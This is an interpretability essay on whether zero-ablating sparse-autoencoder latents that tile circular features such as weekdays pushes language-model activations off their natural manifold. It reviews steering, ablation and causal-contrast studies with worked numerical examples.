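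Whether a weekday at half or two thirds of its intensity is on the manifold depends on how the manifold is defined. If each feature is either absent or somewhere on its ring, these points are off the manifold. But Modell and colleagues let a feature's intensity be any non-negative number, and Gurnee and colleagues define a feature manifold as the curve at every scale, contracting to the origin. Under either of their definitions, the result with three active tiles is on the manifold and the result with two is very close to it. The compact-capture result with three latents is off the manifold under all three definitions, because its radius is too large for its height. For the flat circle, $(-1, 1)$ is off the manifold if the intensity is fixed. If the intensity can vary, the circle's scaled copies fill the whole plane, and $(-1, 1)$ is a point on the circle at 1.41 times the usual strength.

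The practical importance of the weakened weekdays depends on whether the model ever produces such low intensities, and there is little evidence on this. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports the cone shape in SAE reconstructions, but some of the variation in intensity could come from the SAE failing to activate all the relevant latents. Modell and colleagues scaled their reconstructions to length one before plotting them, which discards the intensity. For character counts, Gurnee and colleagues interpret the size of the activation's component in the six-dimensional subspace as the model's confidence in its estimate. If they are right, low intensities should occur wherever that confidence is low.

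Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences that were ambiguous between two days, and their results give a rough scale for weekdays. At an even split between the two days, the activations were 21 to 27% closer to the ring's center, which would be a radius of 0.73 to 0.79 in this example. Zeroing one of three active tiles leaves a radius of 0.67, slightly below that range, and zeroing one of two leaves 0.59. The comparison is loose because they measured distances within the weekday plane, so the activations could have moved straight towards the ring's center without losing height, rather than down the cone.

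When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the center vary between 0.5 and 2 in their artificial data, their SAEs stopped tiling. Zeroing one of two or three active tiles leaves an intensity of 0.5 or 0.67, which is within this range. If real weekdays varied that much and real SAEs behaved the same way, the SAEs would not tile them. Tiles would then be a sign that the feature usually has a similar intensity whenever it is present, which would make the weakened weekdays less natural. This inference is fairly speculative because the artificial data, unlike a cone, filled every direction of its space.

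An activation can be unnatural even when its weekday component is natural. The tip of the cone is by far the most common state of the weekday feature, but presumably not on the token "Wednesday". After zero ablation, the activation on that token still has the word's other features, such as its capital letter and its role in a phrase about time, but no weekday. The model may never have produced this combination on any text.

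*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives examples of unnatural activations that are harmless to an experiment. It also gives examples of ones that activate pathways natural inputs don't, which makes a false explanation appear correct. Whether an activation is harmless depends on how the later layers respond to it, and we can't determine this from the geometry of the ring.

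## How models respond when an activation leaves the manifold

Suppose a researcher zeroes the Wednesday latent and asks the model which day comes two days after Wednesday. If the model still answers "Friday", the intervention has failed to remove the concept. If it stops answering "Friday", the latent may have carried the concept, or the edit may have produced an activation so unlike the usual ones that the later layers process it badly. The researcher could easily mistake this damage for successful removal of the concept.

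### Positions inside and outside the ring

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues used their circular probe to move Mistral 7B's weekday activation to positions that no prompt produces. At layer 5, they tried 100 angles at each of 21 radii from 0 to 2, where 1 is the ring's usual radius. They recorded which weekday had the highest logit at each position for questions about two, three, four or five days ahead.

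They concluded that the angle encodes the day. A simple model of the later layers shows why the radius might matter so little for the top answer. Suppose that the logit of the answer belonging to day $k$ is

$$\ell_k = b_k + g\,r\cos(\theta - \theta_k),$$

where $r$ and $\theta$ give the activation's position, $\theta_k$ is the angle of day $k$, $g$ is the model's sensitivity, and $b_k$ is a fixed preference for that answer. If the preferences are equal, an activation placed exactly at Wednesday gives the right answer a lead of $0.38g$ at the usual radius and $0.19g$ at half of it. The model is less confident, but its top answer is the same. The angle stops mattering only near the center, where the preferences $b_k$ decide.

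At radius 0, all 100 angles are the same point, so the model has to give the same answer regardless of the original day. Engels and colleagues don't discuss that answer, and it would reveal little, because one weekday always has the highest logit among the seven, even if the model no longer represents the day or puts most of its probability on other words.

As in their main experiment, they set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. This kept the intensity at its normal level as the activation moved across the ring, so the activation never came near the tip of the cone, where zeroing a lone tile would put it. The averaging also removed any other copies of the day, which zeroing a latent leaves in place, so the day may be harder to remove by zeroing than the experiment suggests.

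No prompt produces this averaged background, but the circular edits still worked well in the early layers, so Mistral can evidently handle at least some activations it would never produce on its own.

### Steering along the curve and across it

Measuring the model's whole output distribution can reveal harm that ranking only the seven weekdays would miss. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) recorded this distribution for Llama-3.1-8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They edited the activation on the final token at layer 28 of 32, where it represents the answer rather than the day in the question. Their prompts asked the model to count forward through the weekdays (49 prompts), the months (84) and the alphabet (48), or to add a few years to someone's age (909).

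For each task, they fitted two curves:

1. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged those with the same correct answer, which gives seven averages for the weekdays. A smooth curve through the averages is the activation manifold. For weekdays and months it is a closed loop.
2. They averaged the model's output distributions in the same way. Each distribution has one entry per weekday and one for all other tokens together. They took the square root of every probability, so that ordinary distances between the results correspond to a standard distance between distributions. A smooth curve through these points is the behavior manifold.

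Distances along the activation curve correlated closely with distances along the behavior curve (0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for ages). Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the behavior curve (0.89 for weekdays and 0.36 for ages).

They then moved the activation from one average, $h_0$, to another, $h_1$, in 50 steps. The two routes were

$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big),$$

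where $s$ turns a position along the fitted curve into an activation, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the positions of the two averages. On the curved route, the probability passed through the days in order. On the straight route it jumped between days that aren't neighbors, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight routes, unrelated tokens together had more probability than any single value of the concept. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account of the same work, describes the weekday case, in which the straight route led to predictions that weren't days at all.

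To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they compared the output $p$ at each step with the nearest distribution $q$ on the behavior curve, and added up the distances:

$$E = \sum_{t} -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i(t)}.$$

The inner sum is the overlap of the two distributions, which is 1 if they are identical. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, starting from the straight route and adjusting the activations until the outputs followed the behavior curve. They then checked how well the resulting path matched the activation curve.

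| Task | $E$, curved route | $E$, straight route | Match with activation curve ($R^2$), adjusted path | Match with activation curve ($R^2$), straight route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the straight route was 2.8 times worse, but for weekdays the absolute harm was small. A total of 0.93 over 50 steps corresponds to an average overlap of about 98%. A single step with an overlap of 50% would add 0.69 to the total, so a typical straight route between weekdays could include at most one step that bad. The departure was much larger for ages, where the average overlap on the straight route was about 76%.

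Part of the curved route's advantage comes from its construction, since between Monday and Thursday it passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, where natural outputs are expected. The measure also treats any output far from the behavior curve as unnatural, although some such outputs would be sensible. If a sentence could refer to either Monday or Thursday, the model should give both days a high probability, but this output would score badly because the curve was fitted to questions with one right answer. Probability on words that aren't days is better evidence of harm than distance from the curve.

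Another difference is that the straight route replaced the whole activation, while the curved route replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. This could matter for the age prompts. It probably doesn't matter for the weekday prompts, since 49 prompts can differ in at most 48 independent directions, which 64 components should cover.

I think the reverse experiment is more convincing because the adjustment was made without access to the activation curve.

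Many different activations could have produced the same outputs, but the adjusted paths ended up much closer to the curve than the straight paths they started from.

The steering results are a warning about mean ablation more than about zero ablation. On an idealized flat ring, the midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday is still at full intensity but only 0.22 of the ring's radius from the center. Setting all the weekday tiles to their weekday means would put an activation at the center. Zeroing a single tile also lowers the intensity, which the straight path does not do.

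A result from Wurgaft and colleagues suggests that weaker weekday states can occur naturally. They used sums of up to 20 days in Llama 3.1 70B and averaged the activations separately for small and large sums. The averages formed a series of rings along a curved cylinder. Steering around the first three rings kept the days in order, and the outputs were less certain on the rings for larger sums. The model seems to represent its certainty separately from the day, although uncertainty about an answer may differ from low intensity on the word "Wednesday".

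Similar contrasts between curved and straight routes appeared for positions on a grid that the model had learned from its prompt, and in a small video model of a car on a hill. Halfway along a straight route, the video model generated a car that was blurred or in an ambiguous position.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared curved and straight steering for traits such as power-seeking in two small language models. Curved steering usually worked better. On highly curved artificial data, it also stayed about three times closer to the data than straight steering did. However, nobody knows the true shape of a trait like power-seeking, and a more flexible method might do better for reasons other than matching that shape.

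### Whether the fitted curve is a manifold

The blogger deepmanifold, in *Single Token Geometry 04*, objects that Wurgaft and colleagues never define "manifold" precisely. Saying that a surface looks flat from close up doesn't explain what produces it, or why an edit along it should remain meaningful to the network. deepmanifold also points out that the curves are constructions fitted to observed activations and outputs.

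This is a fair objection for weekdays. A smooth curve can pass through any seven points, and Gupta and colleagues found almost no movement along the arcs between neighboring days. Most points on the fitted loop may therefore be as unnatural as points inside it. The objection doesn't undermine the measured outputs, which depend only on the activations that the researchers put into the model. (Much of the rest of the post promotes the author's own theory of neural networks, without a test that would favor it here.)

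### When unnatural activations mislead

Many interventions produce unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves this for swaps of single coordinates. If natural activations fill a disk of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of $u$ with the second coordinate of $v$ gives a point outside the disk whenever

$$u_1^2 + v_2^2 > r^2.$$

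Swapping coordinates between two points on a circle can produce a point off the circle. On a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, combining the x-coordinate of the rightmost point with the y-coordinate of the topmost point gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the center. Trying every possible swap is guaranteed to produce such points.

One safeguard would be to measure how far an edited activation is from natural ones and distrust the distant cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this on four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They added hidden pathways that were inactive on all of their normal prompts but could become active after an intervention. They then turned each pathway off to see whether an intervention had depended on it.

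The interventions were meant to change, for example, a pronoun from "he" to "she" or a verb from singular to plural. Liu and Chen tested whether distance from natural activations could identify which successful interventions had worked only through a hidden pathway. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is random guessing, two common distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and never more than 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task, the interventions that worked only through a hidden pathway were closer to natural activations than the sound ones.

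Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer. If the new answer depended on neurons outside that range, it weakened or disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

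In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons with activations outside their usual range. The figure was about 30% for one type of intervention on verbs in Qwen2.5-7B, but that intervention used a trained direction and was designed to avoid the directions that normally carry the information. Training seems to account for much of this risk because it can search for any pathway that produces the desired answer, and zeroing a latent involves no such search. However, none of these interventions zeroed SAE latents, and the test can miss unusual combinations of neurons whose activations are each within their usual range.

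### Predicting the effect of zeroing one latent

Guo and colleagues studied single-latent ablation directly, in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE for each. They first proved a limit on what anyone can learn by watching a model without intervening. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output as a function of its activation, and let $V$ contain all the directions in which the observed activations differ from each other. For any direction $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$, and any observed activation $x_1$, define

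$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1).$$

$F_\zeta$ gives the same output as $F$ on every observed activation. But after an edit $\Delta$, the two outputs differ by $\zeta \cdot \Delta$, which could be any number if the edit goes outside $V$. The observations therefore can't determine the size or even the sign of the edit's effect.

In the idealized weekday ring, the seven points $(\cos a, \sin a, 1)$ differ only in their first two coordinates. Two models could answer every weekday question identically but respond quite differently to a change in the third coordinate, the intensity. Zeroing a lone tile changes the intensity, so no number of ordinary weekday sentences at full intensity would be enough to predict the result.

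In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a median of 99.4 to 99.8% of the length of the average zero-ablation edit lay outside the observed directions. They compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, which can differ in at most ten directions, so almost any edit would fall mostly outside those directions. The result therefore doesn't show that the edited activations were unnatural.

The model's gradient supplies the missing information because it gives the slope of the output in every direction, including those in which the data never vary. Guo and colleagues multiplied this slope by the edit to predict each ablation's effect. Among ablations that had any effect, the prediction had the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for a linear probe fitted to the observations. The probe scored below 50% mainly because it used only the final token. When a latent was inactive there,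 the probe predicted no change, which counted as a miss.

This is some evidence against widespread harm from leaving the manifold. If zeroing a latent usually moved the activation into a region where the model behaved erratically, the slope at the original activation would predict the result poorly. The sizes of the effects were harder to predict. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only about 0.6 in the Gemma models.

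Larger edits were less predictable too. When Guo and colleagues steered along a latent's direction by up to its highest observed value, the gradient nearly always predicted the sign of the effect correctly. At five times that value, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. Zeroing a latent never moves the activation further than the latent's value, so at any one token it stays within the range where the gradient worked well. Zeroing ten latents together can move it further. In one example about the language of Italy, the gradient predicted that removing either of two sets of latents would make "Italian" more likely, but removing either one made it less likely.

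Most of the study's main analysis used latents with a statistical link to the answer, in tasks such as naming capitals, finding the last letter of a word and adding numbers. The study did not select latents for tiling manifolds. Some of the arithmetic latents may well tile a number feature, but Guo and colleagues didn't check.

### Latents that cancel each other

The closest thing to a direct test involves latents that tile a line instead of a circle. In many language models, a few coordinates take very large values on certain tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in ten models, these values cause 70 to 99.9% of the activation variance to lie along a single direction, the first principal component. TopK SAEs usually spread this direction over 38 to 106 latents that point only partly along it, although one latent pointing along it could represent it.

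Those latents also point partly sideways, and their sideways parts can cancel. Take two latents with directions $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$, where the first coordinate is the dominant direction. If both have the value 10, they add up to $(10, 0)$. Zeroing the first leaves

$$(5,\; -8.7).$$

The edit halves the dominant component and leaves a large component perpendicular to it that the original activation did not have.

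To find out which change causes the damage, the researchers split each important latent's contribution into the part along the dominant direction and the part perpendicular to it. In the four models they tested, removing only the perpendicular part reproduced 88 to 100% of the average increase in prediction error. Most of the damage came from disturbing other directions, and very little came from losing part of what the tiles jointly represent. A researcher who saw only the damage could easily conclude that each tile represented something important.

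The choice of replacement value also affected which latents looked important. When the researchers replaced a latent's value at every token in GPT-2 with a random draw from its usual values, most of which would be zero, only 4% of the 50 top-ranked latents reappeared in an SAE from another training run. When they replaced only nonzero values, and only with other nonzero values, 83% reappeared. The second method gave only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B, so it doesn't reliably make the top-ranked latents reappear.

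Weekday tiles could cancel in the same way. Tiles on either side of Wednesday pull the activation in opposite directions around the ring, and real decoder directions may also have parts outside the weekday subspace. But weekday latents presumably have far smaller values than latents that reconstruct massive activations, so whatever is left uncancelled after setting one to zero should be smaller too. The same split would settle this by comparing the effect of removing only the part of a tile inside the weekday subspace with the effect of removing only the part outside it.

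### Zeroing a single weekday latent

No published experiment appears to zero single weekday, month or number latents and track both the activation and the model's output. Suitable latents exist, since Bhalla and colleagues found some that are selective for each day of the week. An experiment would need to record the day and intensity after the edit, along with the probabilities of the original answer, the other weekdays and all remaining words. These measurements would separate four outcomes:

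| Outcome | Weekday part of the activation | Likely output | Closest existing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day survives | Same angle, lower intensity | Same answer, less confident | Changing the radius in Mistral |
| The day changes | Angle of another day | Answer for that day | Moving the day around the circle |
| The day is gone | Center of the ring or tip of the cone | No dependence on the original day | Averaging over weekday prompts |
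| The edit does harm | Any position | Unrelated words, or worse predictions elsewhere | Straight-line steering; latents that cancel |

When only one latent represents a weekday, setting it to zero can also remove the information that the word is a weekday. The model might then sensibly give an answer that isn't a weekday, so such an answer wouldn't by itself prove that the edit harmed the model's processing. A useful control would be to make edits of the same size that are unrelated to weekdays.

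*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used a control of this kind for sets of latents. Zeroing nine latents chosen for one task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while zeroing nine random, similarly active latents cut it only to 93.6% on average. So removing several active latents is not especially harmful in itself, at least in that task.

In image models, too, suppressing a latent can fail to remove a concept. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suppressing single latents in an image classifier never changed the predicted class, even on the 50 images that activated each latent most.

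Indirect evidence suggests that setting one weekday latent to zero is more likely to fail to remove the day than to cause serious harm. The angle seems to determine Mistral's answer over a wide range of radii, other copies of the day may survive the edit, and most single-latent ablations have effects in the direction the gradient predicts. Serious harm is most plausible for latents whose very large values cancel against those of other latents, and nobody has shown that weekday latents behave this way.

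## Whether zero is a latent's natural "off" state

Researchers who zero a latent usually assume that zero means "off". If a latent at zero means only that something is absent, zero ablation removes that thing and nothing else. This assumption is good for many latents but becomes unreliable when several latents share one feature.

### The case for zero

A latent is zero on almost every token. Bhalla and colleagues trained some SAEs with 32,768 latents and 64 active at once, so the average latent in them is zero on about 99.8% of tokens. A latent at zero adds nothing to the reconstruction, so setting it to zero has the same effect as deleting its direction from the dictionary.

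Training also favors zero, because an active latent adds to the L1 penalty or, in a TopK SAE, uses one of the $k$ available places.

Zero is also the lowest value that most latents can have. The output of a neuron or an attention head usually has no such endpoint, and some heads may never output zero on real text. Marks and colleagues treat latents and neurons differently for this kind of comparison. To see how well they could remove gender from their classifier of professors and nurses if they had balanced labels, they set 55 latents to zero, but they set 55 neurons to their means. The classifier's match with gender fell to 54.3% with the latents and only to 73.2% with the neurons. (Some of that gap could come from the different baselines.)

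The idea of a normal state also appears in the philosophy of causation. Hitchcock and Knobe's *Cause and Norm* (2009) argues that people look for causes by asking whether the outcome would have changed if something abnormal had been more normal. In one story, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from the desk of a receptionist, who later needs one and has none left. Either could have prevented this, but only the assistant was allowed to take pens. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average agreement was 5.2 that the professor caused the problem and 2.8 that the assistant did. Hitchcock and Knobe think people's sense of "normal" combines what usually happens with what ought to happen, including how a machine ought to work. Zero fits both parts loosely, since latents are usually zero and training penalizes other values.

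Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, make this more formal. They use "default" for the typical value of a single variable and "normal" for a world, meaning an assignment of values to all the variables. A default is what one assumes unless further information overrides it. For example, it's reasonable to assume that a bird can fly until one learns that it is a penguin.

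### One latent and the rest of the activation

Suppose that one token in 1,000 is a weekday and that seven tiles share the weekdays equally, with one active at a time. Each tile is then active on one token in 7,000, so

$$P(z_j = 0) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{7000} \approx 99.986\%.$$

But the seven tiles are never all zero on a weekday token:

$$P(z_1 = \dots = z_7 = 0 \mid \text{weekday}) = 0.$$

Looking at each tile separately doesn't reveal this. Each tile is zero on six out of seven weekday tokens. If the tiles were independent, all seven would be zero on 34% of them.

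Zero is therefore the default for the Wednesday tile when nothing else is known about the token, but the word "Wednesday" overrides that default, just as learning that a bird is a penguin overrides the assumption that it can fly. Zeroing the tile on that word leaves all seven tiles at zero, which is very common across all text but never happens on a word that names a day. The other six tiles don't reveal the problem, because they are zero both on "Wednesday" and on words that don't name a day, but the rest of the activation still represents the word's other features and so does reveal it.

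When tiles overlap, the set of active latents is enough on its own to reveal that one was zeroed. In the earlier dilution example, the latents came in pairs that were always active together. If a researcher zeroes one latent in a pair and leaves the other active, the resulting combination never occurs in the text.

Halpern and Hitchcock's framework allows for this because they assume that variables typically depend on each other in the usual way. In one of their examples, flowers die because the weather is hot and a neighbor doesn't water them. Dying is typical for flowers in those conditions, even if it isn't typical otherwise. Similarly, the Wednesday tile is typically active on the word "Wednesday". Zeroing the tile makes its value more typical overall but breaks its typical relation to the word. By their rough guidelines, neither the original nor the edited state would clearly be more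 normal.

Setting any latent to zero on text it reliably responds to produces a combination that almost never occurs naturally, so an unusual combination can't be the whole objection to zeroing a tile. Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script, for example, should be active on nearly all Arabic text. Interventions are supposed to break the usual relation between a latent and the text, because they fix a variable's value regardless of its usual causes. The more specific problem with a tile is that its zero doesn't correspond to any single alternative. The Wednesday tile is zero on Friday, on Monday and in text unrelated to days, such as a soup recipe.

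### Wednesday rather than Friday, or rather than no weekday

Some philosophers think a claim about causes is incomplete unless it specifies the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* credits Jonathan Schaffer with a 2005 version in which causation relates four things, so that $c$ rather than $c^*$ causes $e$ rather than $e^*$. A rough test for such a claim is whether $e^*$ would have happened if $c^*$ had.

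Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* illustrates the idea with a train switch that has three settings. "Local" takes the train slowly to the station, "express" takes it there quickly, and "broken" sends it to disaster. Someone sets the switch to "local" and the passengers arrive slowly. The setting caused them to arrive if the alternative was "broken". If the alternative was "express", they would have arrived anyway, so the setting only caused them to arrive slowly rather than quickly.

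A researcher could also compare the prompt "Two days from Wednesday is" with several alternatives. One names Friday instead, which makes the right answer "Sunday". The researcher could then ask whether naming Wednesday rather than Friday caused the model to answer "Friday" rather than "Sunday". Another names no weekday, as in "Two days from Christmas is". With that comparison, the researcher could ask whether naming Wednesday rather than no weekday caused the model to answer with a weekday at all.

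Zeroing the Wednesday latent can't show what the model would do if the day were Friday, because the Friday latent stays at zero. To test that, the researcher would also need to turn on the Friday latent.

Zeroing the Wednesday tile isn't a reliable way to answer the question about no weekday either. The activation reaches the tip of the cone only if that tile carries the entire feature, which the researcher can't establish from the tile alone. Even when the activation does reach the tip, the researcher learns little about Wednesday in particular, because zeroing the Friday tile in a Friday sentence leads to the same point.

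Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, allows a set of alternatives for both the cause and the effect, but argues that causation is then well defined only if all or none of the cause's alternatives are related in the right way to the effect's. "The Wednesday tile is zero" fails this condition for many questions, such as why the model answered "Friday" rather than another weekday. The tile is zero when the prompt contains any of the other six days, and also when it contains "Christmas". The model should answer with another weekday for any of those six days, but not for "Christmas".

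Treating zero as a latent's default fixes the alternative its value is compared with before anyone has asked a question. Schaffer compares defaults with contrasts and argues that specifying what the cause and the effect are each contrasted with is enough to explain why people's causal claims change with context. The choice of alternative makes no difference for a feature that is either on or off, because there is only one, but a weekday can be contrasted with any of the six other days or with no weekday at all.

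### How overlapping latents distort importance scores

If several latents represent the same thing, each can get a low importance score from zero ablation even though the group matters a great deal.

Suppose the model has to choose between two answers, and three equally active tiles represent the day. Let $\rho$ be the intensity of the weekday feature, and suppose the probability of the right answer is

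$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\rho}}.$$

Each tile contributes a third of the intensity.

| Tiles set to zero | Intensity | Probability of the right answer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.998 | 0 |
| One | 0.67 | 0.982 | 0.016 |
| Two | 0.33 | 0.881 | 0.117 |
| All three | 0 | 0.500 | 0.498 |

The three single-tile scores add up to 0.047, less than a tenth of the group's effect. A researcher who kept only latents with a score above 0.05 would discard all three and conclude that the weekday hardly matters.

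Part of the problem in this example is the choice of output measure. In log-odds, zeroing one tile lowers the output by 2 and zeroing all three lowers it by 6, so the single effects add up exactly. But log-odds won't help if the redundancy comes from how the later layers work. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. With 1 for "happens" and 0 for "doesn't happen", the fire is

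$$F = \max(L, M).$$

When lightning and a lit match each suffice to start a fire and both occur, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both prevents the fire. Similarly, if the later layers responded in the same way as long as any weekday tile was active, each tile would score zero on every measure.

Single scores can also be too high. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both the lightning and the match, removing either one prevents the fire. The two effects then add up to twice the effect of removing both.

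The definition of causation that Halpern and Hitchcock start from counts both the lightning and the match as causes when either would have been enough, because it checks whether the match would have made a difference without the lightning. The same check works for tiles if the researcher already knows which latents belong to the group. Removing one tile lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.381 when the other two are already at zero, compared with 0.016 when they are active.

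Tiles can get low scores even if they don't overlap. Suppose there are seven tiles, one for each day of the week, and zeroing a tile lowers the output measure by 0.5 on its own day and has no effect on other days. Over a set of sentences balanced across the seven days, each tile's average score is only about 0.07. In this case the scores add up to the effect of zeroing the whole group, but every tile might still fall below the threshold for inclusion in a circuit.

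### The baselines behind sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues filter latents by threshold in this way. In one of their circuits for subject-verb agreement, they kept only latents and error terms with an estimated effect of more than 0.1, which left 86. Their baseline depends on the step:

| Step | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Scoring latents on matched sentences | The value from the other sentence in the pair |
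| Scoring latents for the profession classifier | Zero |
| Scoring latents for automatically discovered behaviors | Zero |
| Checking the subject-verb circuits | The mean at the same token position |

For a pair such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they define the effect of latent $j$ as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z_j = z_j') - m(x),$$

where $x$ is the original sentence, $z_j'$ is the latent's value in the other sentence, and $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". This comes close to Schaffer's four-part form, with singular rather than plural as the cause and "is" rather than "are" as the effect. The match isn't perfect, because the score swaps one latent at a time. If one latent represents "singular" and another "plural", swapping only the first leaves the activation with neither, and swapping only the second leaves it with both.

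To check a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its mean and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

$M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with everything set to its mean. The empty circuit still has information about the task, such as that the sentence needs a verb, but none about the particular sentence. In the weekday example, its activation would be at the center of the ring, so the comparison is between Wednesday and an unspecified weekday.

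Scoring latents with swaps works fairly well with measuring faithfulness against a mean baseline. A latent with the same value in both sentences of every pair scores zero and stays out of the circuit, but the mean baseline preserves its value. Scoring latents against a zero baseline would work less well with mean-based faithfulness. A latent for "some weekday" could score highly and then add nothing to faithfulness, because its mean over weekday sentences already supplies what the circuit needs. Marks and colleagues avoid this mismatch because they measured faithfulness only for the subject-verb circuits, which they had found with swaps.

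Redundancy doesn't seem to have been a serious problem for subject-verb agreement. Removing only a few latents and error terms from the circuits eliminated the model's performance, whereas doing so with neurons required removing hundreds. But grammatical number has only two values in English, so this doesn't show that the method would find all the latents that tile a curved feature.

The estimated effect also depends on the estimation method. The method that takes the least compute multiplies the gradient at the original activation by the change in the latent. In the example with three tiles, this gives each tile a score of about 0.005, even lower than the true effect of 0.016 for a single tile, because the output is nearly flat when all three are active. Marks and colleagues instead used gradients at ten points between the original value and the baseline, and found this considerably more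 accurate in the early layers.

Researchers can calculate these gradients in parallel for latents that don't depend on each other. If all three tiles move towards zero together, and the average uses enough points, each tile gets a third of the joint effect, or about 0.17. This is a much better guide to the group's importance, but it no longer estimates the effect of zeroing one tile.

### What optimal ablation would repair

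If zero is a poor baseline, one option is to search for a better one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replace a component's value with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; E\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X,a),\, M(X))\big].$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal output, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. In practice, gradient descent improves $a$, starting from the component's mean.

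They distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. It can delete information the model needed, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat the input like a different one, or in a way it never treated any training input. A researcher who wants to know what a component contributes is interested in deletion.

No replacement that ignores the input can have a smaller average effect than the optimal constant. This includes values drawn at random, since their average loss is an average of the losses from different constants and can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra damage from zero ablation, mean ablation or swaps to spoofing.

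This additional damage can be large. They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks (the other main type of transformer layer) in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, optimal ablation had only 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of the effect of random swaps and 33% of the effect of mean ablation. Swaps from matched sentences with different names, which should cause less spoofing, had a rank correlation of 0.907 with optimal ablation and 0.590 with zero ablation.

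Zero was therefore a bad choice for these components. The results probably don't carry over to SAE latents, because zero is an ordinary value for a latent. Over general text, the optimal constant for a weekday tile, such as one for Wednesday, should be very close to zero, since any larger constant would add part of the Wednesday representation to thousands of unrelated tokens. Optimal ablation would then be almost the same as zero ablation.

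Setting a latent to its optimal constant would help more when zero is not neutral, as with the first latent in the two-latent circle, where zero meant "far left". That latent's optimal constant would probably be close to 1, which would put the activations on a line through the center of the circle.

Optimal ablation wouldn't fix the low scores of overlapping tiles. When both methods use the same loss, optimal ablation can't give a latent a higher score than zero ablation does, so redundant latents would look even less important. A researcher also couldn't find the best constant for each latent separately and then combine them, because the best constants depend on which other components are ablated. Li and Janson consider it intractable to recalculate the constants for every possible circuit.

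Their distinction also shows a problem with ablating only one tile. Take a dataset of weekday sentences and an SAE with one tile per day. Zeroing the Wednesday tile moves Wednesday to the tip of the cone and leaves the other six days in place. The seven positions are still different, so a classifier could still identify the day every time, and in the strict sense the edit deletes no information about which day it is. The model may fail because it can't interpret Wednesday's new position, but this would be closer to spoofing than to deletion.

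Optimal ablation of a single tile would usually have the same problem, because Wednesday would still have its own position. To remove the information, the researcher would have to set all seven tiles to constants. Even then, Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, since every constant might convey something to the model. As with mean ablation, the result would also depend on the dataset used to determine the replacement values.

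### Where zero still works

Researchers can still use zero for one-dimensional features. If one latent represents one feature that can only be present or absent, zero means the feature is absent. The latent for Arabic script is probably close to this, although some of the effect of zeroing it could still come from the unusual combination of Arabic text and an inactive Arabic latent. The main requirement is that no other latents represent the same feature, which a researcher can't tell from the label.

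Zero can also be a natural "off" state for an entire group of latents. In the weekday example, all seven tiles are zero on 99.9% of tokens, when no weekday is present. Setting all seven to zero is therefore a natural way to compare Wednesday with no weekday, as long as the latents capture the feature well and don't rely on a bias as the two-latent circle does. Comparing Wednesday with Friday requires a different intervention on the group.

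Encouragingly, zeroing 55 latents together removed almost all of the professor/nurse classifier's dependence on gender. When Marks and colleagues retrained the edited classifier on the original biased data, its accuracy on profession rose from 88.5% to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. The improvement suggests that zeroing the latents had also disrupted some of what the classifier used to recognize professions, or at least left it poorly calibrated. Marks and colleagues didn't test whether another baseline would have avoided this.

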